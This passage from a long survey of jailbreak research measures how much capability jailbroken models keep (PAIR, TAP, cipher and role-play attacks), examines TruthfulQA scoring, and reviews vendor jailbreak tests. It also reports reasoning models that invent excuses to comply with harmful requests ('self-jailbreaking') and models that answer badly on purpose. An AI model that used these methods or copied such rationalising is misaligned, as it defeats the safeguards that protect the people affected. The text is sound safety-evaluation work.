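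PAIR's loss might occur because the added story or role distracts the model, or because the rewriting changes the question. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated the second cause and added a version of PAIR in which the rewriting model had to leave the question unchanged, but the 91% appears to come from the unrestricted version. The attacker gets a wrong answer in both cases, but the cause matters for predicting whether a more capable model would do better, because no model can recover a number that the rewriting has removed.

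### Harder problems and real safety training

The jailbreak tax did not rise steadily with problem difficulty, even though harder problems leave more room for error. Nikolić and colleagues compared GSM8K with levels 1, 3 and 5 of MATH, using the 70B model with a system prompt. The model's baseline accuracy fell from 93.9% on GSM8K to 44.5% on level 5. At level 5, translation and TAP each removed over 40% of that baseline accuracy, and PAIR removed over 80%. But the taxes for PAIR and TAP were highest on GSM8K, the easiest set.

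Results were similar when the refusals came from fine-tuning instead of a system prompt. On EvilMath, PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%. This loss can't be compared directly with the 91%, because the model, questions and baseline source all differ.

One EvilMath problem, a comparison of two workers' earnings over 20 shipments, shows how such an error can arise. The model had solved the UnicornMath version correctly, answering 20 kilograms. After a many-shot prompt with 100 examples, it gave a detailed explanation for the EvilMath version but needlessly divided the shipments between different rates of pay and got 7. The model did not refuse, and a judge without the right answer could easily have accepted its reply.

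EvilMath is the closest of the three methods to a real jailbreak because it uses a commercial model's own safety training, but only the wording of its questions is harmful, and the arithmetic is ordinary school work. A model that answers a truly forbidden prompt may also deliberately answer badly, as in the false replies that Wu and colleagues collected, whereas a model trained only to refuse mathematics has not learned to do this. The jailbreak tax on dangerous requests could therefore be higher than these tests suggest. Nikolić and colleagues propose that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers could then measure the tax directly on harmful tasks whose answers can be marked reliably, for example in cybersecurity.

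### A test on newer models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, studied the jailbreak tax on newer models from Anthropic, where they work. They gathered 28 jailbreaks from academic papers, professional testers and a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Nineteen disguise the text with a code or cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role play, inserted instructions and optimised strings.

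They put the jailbreaks around questions that are harmless in themselves, so they had no need to create a pseudo-aligned model. A fall in accuracy then shows the cost of the added text. All five tests were multiple-choice:

- GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science.
- WMDP Bio is the biology part of the test that Nikolić and colleagues used.
- VCT asks about virology, and the study used only its text questions.
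- ProtocolQA asks about laboratory protocols.
- CloningScenarios poses long problems about DNA cloning.

Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways, some of which requested an immediate answer while others had the model reason, decode the text or criticise its own answer first. For each combination of jailbreak, test and model, they kept the accuracy of the best of the ten. They chose the baseline in the same way, which keeps the comparison fair. The relative loss is

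1 − accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it.

This has the same form as the jailbreak tax, but it covers every question, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

The table shows results for two of the tests, averaged over the jailbreaks, and the mean relative loss over all five tests. Zhu and colleagues report the first and last values in the right-hand column, and the others follow from their published accuracies.

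| Model | GPQA, plain | GPQA, jailbroken | WMDP Bio, plain | WMDP Bio, jailbroken | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 7.7% |

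The trend is steeper after correcting for guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. If only accuracy above 25% counts, Haiku 4.5's loss on GPQA rises from 39% to 64%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning rises only from 5.5% to 7.6%.

CloningScenarios accounts for most of the remaining 7.7%. On that test, the jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of about 25%, compared with an average loss of 3.5% on the other four tests. Without the extra reasoning, the loss on CloningScenarios was only 17%, because accuracy on the plain questions was much lower (75.8%). The extra reasoning also raised accuracy on the jailbroken questions, but by much less.

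A jailbroken model's remaining accuracy matters more to an attacker than the share it lost. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 was more accurate on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Under the strongest optimised attack in the study, which also evaded Anthropic's filters in most attempts, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only about 2% of its accuracy.

### Ciphers, reasoning and length

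Much of the improvement came from decoding ciphers more successfully. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from three of the models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between accuracy and whether the model had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, though a few remained hard for every model.

By contrast, the accuracy loss from role play and inserted instructions dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then generally stayed below 10%. The average over all 28 jailbreaks therefore overstates how much accuracy a current model loses to ordinary framing text.

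To compare recall with reasoning, Zhu and colleagues calculated a "reasoning gap" for each test, which is the difference between the best accuracy with reasoning and the accuracy when the model answers immediately, both measured without a jailbreak. The gap was 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA. Averaged over all models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA.

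The reasoning gap and the loss of accuracy were closely related in the three strongest models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in each. The relationship was weaker in Sonnet 4 and absent in Haiku 4.5, which lost about a third of its accuracy on everything. A model that can't decode a question fails regardless of how much reasoning the question requires.

Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests. Length is another possible explanation, since jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens on CloningScenarios, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. CloningScenarios also had the highest average loss, about 25%, although its reasoning gap of 17 points was smaller than GPQA's. Long questions become very long when encoded, which may hurt accuracy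 regardless of how much reasoning they need.

These results are consistent with the lack of a trend with difficulty on MATH. Every mathematics problem in the first study needed several steps of reasoning, whereas WMDP Bio mostly needs recall. A jailbreak could interfere with reasoning in general without doing more damage as the problems get harder.

### Why the two studies disagree about capability

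Nikolić and colleagues found that most jailbreaks reduced accuracy by roughly as much in larger models as in smaller ones, but Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models did clearly better. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
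| Jailbreaks | Eight, two of which rewrite each prompt with another model | 28, mostly ciphers, none of which need a model to rewrite the question |
| Refusal to overcome | Induced on purpose | Little or none |
| Answers counted | Non-refusals | All |
| Way of asking | One prescribed format | Best of ten |
| Headline figure | Worst jailbreak: about 92% | Average jailbreak: 33.1% to 7.7% |

The headline figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because one describes the worst jailbreak and the other an average. A few jailbreaks can do great damage even when the average is low. But the studies still disagree about capability, since each compared its own models by a consistent method.

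The two studies probably reached different results mostly because they tested different kinds of jailbreak. A cipher preserves the question, so a model that decodes well enough can recover it. Rewriting may lose part of the question, and a more capable model can't recover what is missing. Nikolić and colleagues reported the largest losses for PAIR and TAP, which both rewrite the question. Zhu and colleagues tested neither method.

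The two studies' models also cover different ranges of capability. On WMDP's biology questions, Llama 3.1 405B had a baseline of 82.8%, close to the 82.2% of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study. The tax may start to fall only at about the capability level where the older study's range ended. This comparison is rough because WMDP is a poor measure of the ability to work through a jailbreak. Sonnet 4 scored only about three points higher than Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak, but nearly 19 points higher with one.

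Keeping the best of ten strategies may have steepened the trend. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 most often did best when they answered immediately, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning most often did best when they decoded the text first. A single fixed strategy would have hidden some of what the stronger models could do. Zhu and colleagues argue that a determined attacker would also look for the best strategy. But an attacker would find it no easier than a researcher to grade answers to forbidden prompts, so they would have to choose a strategy using harmless questions and hope it also worked on forbidden ones.

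The highest of ten scores also partly reflects luck, especially on a small test. The scores on CloningScenarios are consistent with a test of 33 questions, where one answer is worth about three percentage points. Luck raises the baseline too, but scores near 100% have less room to rise, so the method may slightly understate the loss in the strongest models.

Five of the ten strategies used two messages, the second of which gave the answer options in plain text. A model that had failed to decode the question could therefore still make an informed guess from the options. Someone who wants a full set of instructions has no such options to give the model, so accuracy on these tests may exceed the quality of a free-form answer under the same jailbreak. It is unclear how much the options raised the scores.

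Refusals could push the result in the other direction. Some of the jailbreaks look suspicious even when the question is harmless, and any refusal they provoked counted as lost ability. If weaker models refused more often, part of the apparent benefit of capability would be a difference in willingness to answer. The first study avoids this problem by leaving refusals out of its measure.

Testing both sets of jailbreaks on both families of models, with refusals scored separately, could settle the question. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold for other families and call for others to test it, but no independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. They also recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. One family of models is enough to support that advice, because a single capable model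 that keeps its abilities when jailbroken is a counterexample.

### Tasks for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or an email program. For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks in eleven categories, or 440 with variations, and built simulated tools for them. Because they controlled the tools, they knew in advance which actions would complete each task, so they could grade harmful tasks directly.

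A checklist for each task gives partial credit, for example for calling the right tools in the right order or writing to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether a message is on topic. Every task also has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, which provides a baseline for ability.

The team tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 with one jailbreak, a fixed template adapted from chat models. The table shows six of them.

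| Model | Refused without jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak | Score on non-refused harmful tasks, with jailbreak | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 2.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 90.5% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
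| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

GPT-4o mini had the largest jailbreak tax of all 15 models, about 13%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was close to zero. The same template did not change how often Llama 3.1 405B refused, and it made Claude 3 Haiku refuse slightly more often. Nikolić and colleagues accept AgentHarm's finding of little loss of ability, but note that it comes from a single jailbreak.

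The harmless tasks are an imperfect baseline because they may differ in difficulty from the harmful ones. Without a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0% on the few harmful tasks that it did not refuse. Compared with that score, the jailbreak lowered its performance by 10%. But those tasks may have been unusually easy, so the true loss could be anywhere between this estimate and the one based on harmless tasks.

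Some of the lost marks also came from unwillingness. On tasks it did not refuse, GPT-4o sometimes wrote a respectful message where the task called for an abusive one, which lowered its score on those tasks even though it was capable of writing the abusive message.

The agent setting itself seemed to weaken refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of the tasks as similar chat requests that needed no tools. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks, and the three Claude models tested also refused more in chat. The chat requests did not match the agent tasks exactly, so the wording could account for some of the difference.

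Zhu and colleagues found a much greater loss in a preliminary test of their own, in which Opus 4.6 carried out open-ended biology research tasks. They used a version of the model trained only to be helpful, so that refusals would not interfere, and ran 30 tasks for each of nine jailbreaks. The average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks reduced it by 40% on average, to about 35%, with losses ranging from under 2% to 76%.

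The 40% may overstate how much performance a skilled attacker would lose. The jailbreaks were designed for single questions, and Zhu and colleagues had to adapt them to long tasks. One jailbreak lowered scores mainly because its added text displaced the task's instructions, a problem an attacker could probably fix. The agents also wrote in cipher only part of the time, and a monitor would probably have detected the plain text in between.

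AgentHarm's template left the task in plain language, whereas five of the nine jailbreaks in the biology test were ciphers. Ciphers can't be the whole explanation, because the other four jailbreaks also reduced the score by more than 10%. Task length may also contribute, since most AgentHarm tasks need only a few tool calls, while a research task depends on a long chain of decisions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small reasoning errors build up from step to step, though they did not test this directly.

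## Truthfulness tests and how the three kinds of benchmark compare

Truthfulness tests look for false answers that a model gives because people often give them, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is usually a slip. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best known of these tests, with 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A model that has learned from human writing may answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

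Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false statement that is probable in the model's training text. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and dropped those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. GPT-3 therefore scored low partly because of how they chose the questions. But when they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the largest models did well, so the form of the questions was probably not the main problem.

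In 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful, but that trend has ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the test's creators, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. A difference in score between two current models may therefore reflect what they know as much as how truthful they are.

### How a refusal scores

An answer counts as truthful in TruthfulQA if it contains no false claims. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would therefore score 100% for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues also score informativeness, where that reply gets 0.1 out of 1 if the question has an answer. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both truthful and informative.

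Changing the context can affect the two scores very differently. Lin and colleagues put several texts before the questions and had people grade GPT-3's answers.

| Text before the question | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary trivia examples (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| A careful professor's instructions, with trivia examples | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
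| Examples in the style of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The instructions told the professor to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. They raised truthfulness by 38 percentage points compared with the default, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 3 points. Nearly all of the gain came from replies that gave little or no information.

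A context that removes refusals has the opposite effect. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers, and *p* the share of those answers that are true. If every refusal counts as truthful,

truthfulness = 1 − *a*(1 − *p*).

Suppose 60% of the model's answers are true (*p*), with or without the context. If the context raises the share of questions the model answers (*a*) from 50% to 100%, truthfulness falls from 80% to 60%, although the answers are just as accurate. The share of questions that get a true answer doubles, from 30% to 60%. A lower truthfulness score therefore doesn't prove that the context changed what the model believes.

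With the conspiracy examples, by contrast, GPT-3 gave informative answers as often as with the default text, so the fall from 20.4% to 12.5% came from its answers being true less often. Three demonstrations were enough to cause this. However, this version of GPT-3 had no safety training, so the result is about imitation, not about bypassing refusals.

Refusals can also hide errors in newer models. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from HalluLens, a test of how often models make up facts. On one task, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of false claims among the answers it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. A context that made it attempt all of them could easily have lowered its accuracy.

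*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) defines truthfulness as being accurate while suppressing as little information as possible, so needless refusals make a model less truthful. Under that definition, a context that removed needless refusals could make a model more truthful while lowering its TruthfulQA score.

The automatic judge can also make the scores unreliable. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model to replace the human graders, and its labels matched theirs on 90–96% of answers in the main tests. When the context made GPT-3 write in the style of a blog post, the match fell to about 80%. The judge often misclassified long or qualified answers, so a context could change the score just by changing the length and style of the answers.

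### Clues in the wording of the answers

Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it is easy to score. In the original version, each correct answer appeared with several wrong ones, some of which were paraphrases of one another. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple set of rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

The test's creators responded with a binary version that pairs one correct answer with one wrong one. Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the original. The creators concluded that the models had probably not exploited the flaw much, because if the extra options had given useful clues, the original should have been easier.

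The answers in the binary version also contain clues to which ones are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the strongest clue. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

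This matters for jailbreak-style contexts because some of them push the model to begin its reply agreeably. A model that became less likely to choose answers starting with "No" would score lower on this test, even if it had no new false beliefs. A loss of refusals is less likely to lower the score, since the model only has to choose between two answers.

Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which their classifier does little better than chance. Fourteen open-weight models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the clues don't seem to distort comparisons between models much. Running the same contexts on both sets would show whether the clues distort comparisons between contexts.

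### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested whether a model that copies false examples still represents the right answer. They used 14 classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence. In the false condition, they swapped the labels between classes, so every example from a given class had the same wrong label.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 65.5% accurate when their labels were correct and 37.4% accurate when they were false. On tasks with more than two classes, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations taught, whereas simple confusion would have produced random errors.

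Halawi and colleagues then read off the answer the model would have given at each layer. Accuracy with true and false demonstrations was similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply at about the same layer on almost every task. When they switched off the layers after the sixteenth, accuracy with false demonstrations rose to 47.7%, while accuracy with true ones barely changed. Evidently, information about the right answer was still present partway through and later processing overrode it. The size of the effect varies widely, since the same change raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

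Copying the swapped labels may also be a correct reading of the task, since a person who saw 40 examples with the same labels swapped might conclude that the labels had new meanings. But this can't explain the whole drop in GPT-J's accuracy, because random labels, which follow no rule, caused a drop about half as large.

### Personas and misleading instructions

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to group the sources in their training text into truthful and untruthful kinds, then infer from the context which kind is writing and continue in the same way. The two kinds of source resemble the competing patterns in the Bayesian account of demonstrations.

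They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A simple classifier using the model's activations could predict somewhat better than chance whether an answer would be truthful before the model began writing it. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on either true or false answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. The table shows the share of truthful answers on the held-out questions and on a second set of common misconceptions.

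| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human graders | Second set, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |

Training on false answers made the model less truthful on both sets. Training on true answers made it much more truthful on TruthfulQA, but the improvement on the second set was too small to rule out chance. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement there may have come from learning that pattern. However, the second set had only 83 questions, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

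Most of this evidence comes from changing the model's weights. Joshi and colleagues also tried demonstrations alone and found that 20 true examples clearly improved truthfulness but 10 did not. They didn't test a prompt that assigns the model a role.

Another experiment, on a very small model trained only on artificial arithmetic, suggests how a persona could work. Some simulated sources in the training data used the true meaning of each operation, and others used a false one. The model's activations held information about both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of source it was imitating. The context seemed to affect which answer the model gave without removing the information about the other. Large language models may not work the same way, but the result is consistent with what Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J.

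A context can also remove a model's restrictions without telling it what to assert. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects when they asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. Some system prompts only told the model to ignore its content policy, while others also told it to be biased against particular groups.

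With the first kind of prompt, neither model showed strong bias on most topics, so lifting a restriction alone did not change much of what the models asserted, at least in this test. With the second kind, both often agreed with the stereotypes, GPT-4 more often than GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely.

The context affected other measures much more. The probability of toxic text was below 32% with ordinary prompts but rose to almost 100% with adversarial ones. The study covered eight areas, including toxicity, privacy and fairness, but not truthfulness, so it can't show whether the contexts that produced toxic text would also lower a TruthfulQA score.

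None of these experiments put the same jailbreak-style context before both TruthfulQA and a set of forbidden prompts. *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (2023) comes closest because it used malicious demonstrations to test open models for hallucination, toxicity and ethics. A direct comparison would need the same models and contexts on both tests, a control without the context, and separate counts of refusals.

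### Reasoning that ends in compliance

Scores on reasoning and harmfulness benchmarks can also change together. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022) found that asking a model to reason step by step could make biased and toxic answers more likely. Models at that time had far less safety training than current ones, and developers had not yet trained them specifically to reason at length.

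Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a much larger effect in models trained to reason. They compared open-weight reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the safety-trained models that developers had built them from. The extra training used harmless material such as mathematics, science and code. With no jailbreak, the 313 StrongREJECT prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original models and 60% to 95% of the time on the reasoning models.

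The reasoning models often supplied their own jailbreak-style context. Before answering, they wrote that the user might be a security professional or that the question might be hypothetical, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in 20–60% of the harmful answers, so the rest must have another cause.

Two details of the method may have raised the success rates. The threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, much looser than the 0.75 out of 1 that Han and colleagues required. Yong and Bach also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, which may have cut some models off before they decided to refuse. These choices are unlikely to explain the whole increase from below 5%.

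The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning first identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the models labelled 95–99% as unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence because every prompt was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

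Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses mattered in 102 cases from one 7-billion-parameter model. They stopped the model at the sentence containing the excuse and regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse. The original sentence moved the model's activations towards compliance and away from perceiving the request as harmful, while the replacement had almost no effect. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm made the model refuse more often.

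The problem was also easy to reduce. Yong and Bach repeated the model's reasoning training with 50 safety examples added to the original 1,000 or so. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained the same kind of excuse, but the model refused anyway. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to weaken refusal, though it can if the training includes no safety examples.

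The training material in Yong and Bach's study was harmless, unlike in the earlier finding of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, made models misbehave in other ways. A developer who checked only reasoning scores before releasing a model like Yong and Bach's would see the intended improvement and miss the loss of refusals.

### What each kind of benchmark counts

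The same reply can be a success on one benchmark and a failure on another.

| | Harmfulness | Knowledge and reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | HarmBench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
| What counts as success | The model complies with a forbidden prompt | The answer matches the correct one | The reply asserts nothing false |
| Effect of a refusal | Counts as a failed attack | Counts as a wrong answer, or drops out of the calculation | Counts as truthful but uninformative |
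| Effect of a fluent false answer | Usually counts as a successful attack, unless the judge checks facts | Counts as wrong | Counts as false |
| What a difference with a context can show | The model complies more or less often | The model answers more or less accurately, if refusals are separate | The model asserts falsehoods more or less often |

### One hundred replies, three scores

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 100 questions with known answers. Before this training, the model answered 80 of them correctly. A tester asks all 100 questions, first without a context and then with one.

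| Reply | Without the context | With the context |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 20 |
| Correct answer | 8 | 64 |
| Fluent false answer | 2 | 16 |

The three kinds of score then give three different impressions of the context.

| Score | Without the context | With the context | How the context looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 80% | Strong |
| Accuracy when the model answers | 80% | 80% | Harmless |
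| Truthfulness | 98% | 84% | Damaging |

The attack success rate rises because the model refuses far less often. Its accuracy when it answers is the same as before the refusal training, so the jailbreak tax is zero. Truthfulness falls because 14 of the former refusals have become false answers. The share of replies that are both truthful and informative rises from 8% to 64%, so the context would look like an improvement if the tester reported that measure instead.

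Now suppose a second context also leaves 20 refusals, but only 40 of the other 80 answers are correct. The attack success rate is again 80%, if the judge doesn't check facts. Accuracy falls to 50%, and truthfulness to 60%. To separate the two causes of the lower truthfulness score, let *a* and *p* be the values without the context, and *a*′ and *p*′ those with it. Then

fall in truthfulness = (*a*′ − *a*)(1 − *p*) + *a*′(*p* − *p*′).

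The first term is the effect of answering more questions, and the second is the effect of answering them less accurately. The terms are 14 points and zero for the first context, and 14 and 24 points for the second, where most of the total effect therefore comes from less accurate answers. This split is only approximate if the model had mainly refused questions it would have got wrong, because answering them would lower its accuracy.

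This calculation is rarely possible in real studies, because they use different questions for each kind of benchmark. Most TruthfulQA questions are harmless, so there are few refusals for a context to remove. A context could therefore get a model to answer most forbidden prompts without changing its TruthfulQA score, and the unchanged score would not be evidence that those answers were true. Tests on pseudo-aligned models avoid this problem if the tester publishes the numbers of refusals, correct answers and false answers separately.

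## Tests and observations of deployed systems

Most jailbreak experiments send prompts straight to a model, but the public uses products, which usually add a system prompt, filters and some monitoring for misuse. OpenAI lists three layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026: trained refusals, safety classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which works after the fact. A success rate for the model alone measures only the trained refusals.

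### From the model's rate to the product's

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer in a share *m* of attempts, and the filters stop a share *b* of those answers. The user then receives a harmful answer in a share

*m* × (1 − *b*)

of attempts. Good filters can therefore make a product much safer than its model, but *b* depends on the attack. The table gives an invented example.

| Context | Model complies (*m*) | Filters stop (*b*) | User gets a harmful answer |
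|---|---|---|---|
| Role play in plain language | 40% | 95% | 2% |
| Request in an unusual form | 10% | 20% | 8% |

The role play would appear four times stronger in a test of the model alone, although it is four times weaker in the product. Multiplying a model's published success rate by a filter's average miss rate is therefore unreliable unless the tester measured both on the same attempts. One attack can also defeat both the model and the filter, as the strongest optimised attack in Zhu and colleagues' study usually did.

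A deployed system can respond to a flagged request by passing it to a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms, with stricter filters on Fable, the public version. On most interfaces, when the filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. When this happens, the risk depends on how the older model responds.

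The system prompt can also raise or lower the rate. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat product, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. But when Anthropic (2026) tested long conversations about elections, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of them without a system prompt and 87% with the claude.ai system prompt. For its successor, Haiku 5.5, the figures were 99% and 98%. The difference for Haiku 4.5 may be partly chance, but it is a reason to test the product itself instead of assuming that each added safeguard helps.

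Two customers may face different safeguards. Anthropic relaxes some of Mythos 5.1's filters for organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that refuses more readily for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester with a new account may get results that don't apply to either group.

### Jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards, so the results describe the model itself. The first test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the tested model refuses to give unsafe help.

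OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests, apparently on this set, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement comes from the choice of prompts. If two equally robust models each failed on 20% of all possible prompts, independently of each other, the older model would fail every prompt in a test set built only from its own failures, while the newer one would fail 20% of them. OpenAI's set is less extreme, since Sol refused most of the cybersecurity prompts, but OpenAI acknowledges that the design lowers the scores of its earlier models.

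Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This guards against Astra doing well only because it was trained on similar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias in the comparison with Sol, because that half was also meant to break older models.

OpenAI's second test avoids much of this problem by using attackers that read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. A grader scores each reply by whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request, which is closer to measuring usefulness than to checking whether Astra refused. OpenAI reports a worst-case result, in which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers that were quite different from those used in its training. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the results on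 the fixed set, though OpenAI designed the attackers, trained the model and defined the scoring.

### Harmful requests to Claude models

Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model of September 2026, include tests that apparently used direct requests without a jailbreak. In one, the model worked as a coding agent and received 61 cybersecurity requests that break Anthropic's rules, ten times each. In another, it controlled a computer and received 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards that it adds in its products.

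| Model | Refused harmful coding requests | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Opus 5.5 did not refuse about 19% of the coding requests even without any jailbreak attempt, so a jailbreak test using these requests would again need a control. The 7.5-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 equals fewer than five of the 61 requests.

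Failure rates appear lower on Anthropic's more ordinary harmful requests. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, though with one try per request, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. On single requests that could encourage disordered eating, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response 95.64% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 96.89% for its predecessor, Opus 5. On claude.ai, the difference between the two models was within the margin of error.

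### Numbers that do not compare

Astra's 91.5% and Opus 5.5's 81.0% do not show that Astra is safer, because they come from different kinds of tests. Astra's figure is for jailbreaks written to defeat older GPT models, while Opus 5.5's is for what seem to be plain requests to a coding agent. The companies also wrote their own policies, so they may disagree about which requests a model should refuse. A reply that gives only safe, partial help counts as a success in OpenAI's general safety tests, which check that a response is not disallowed, but it might not count as a refusal in Anthropic's coding test.

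Figures from a single company can also be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Its figures for an older model may also come from a later version than the one it first released.

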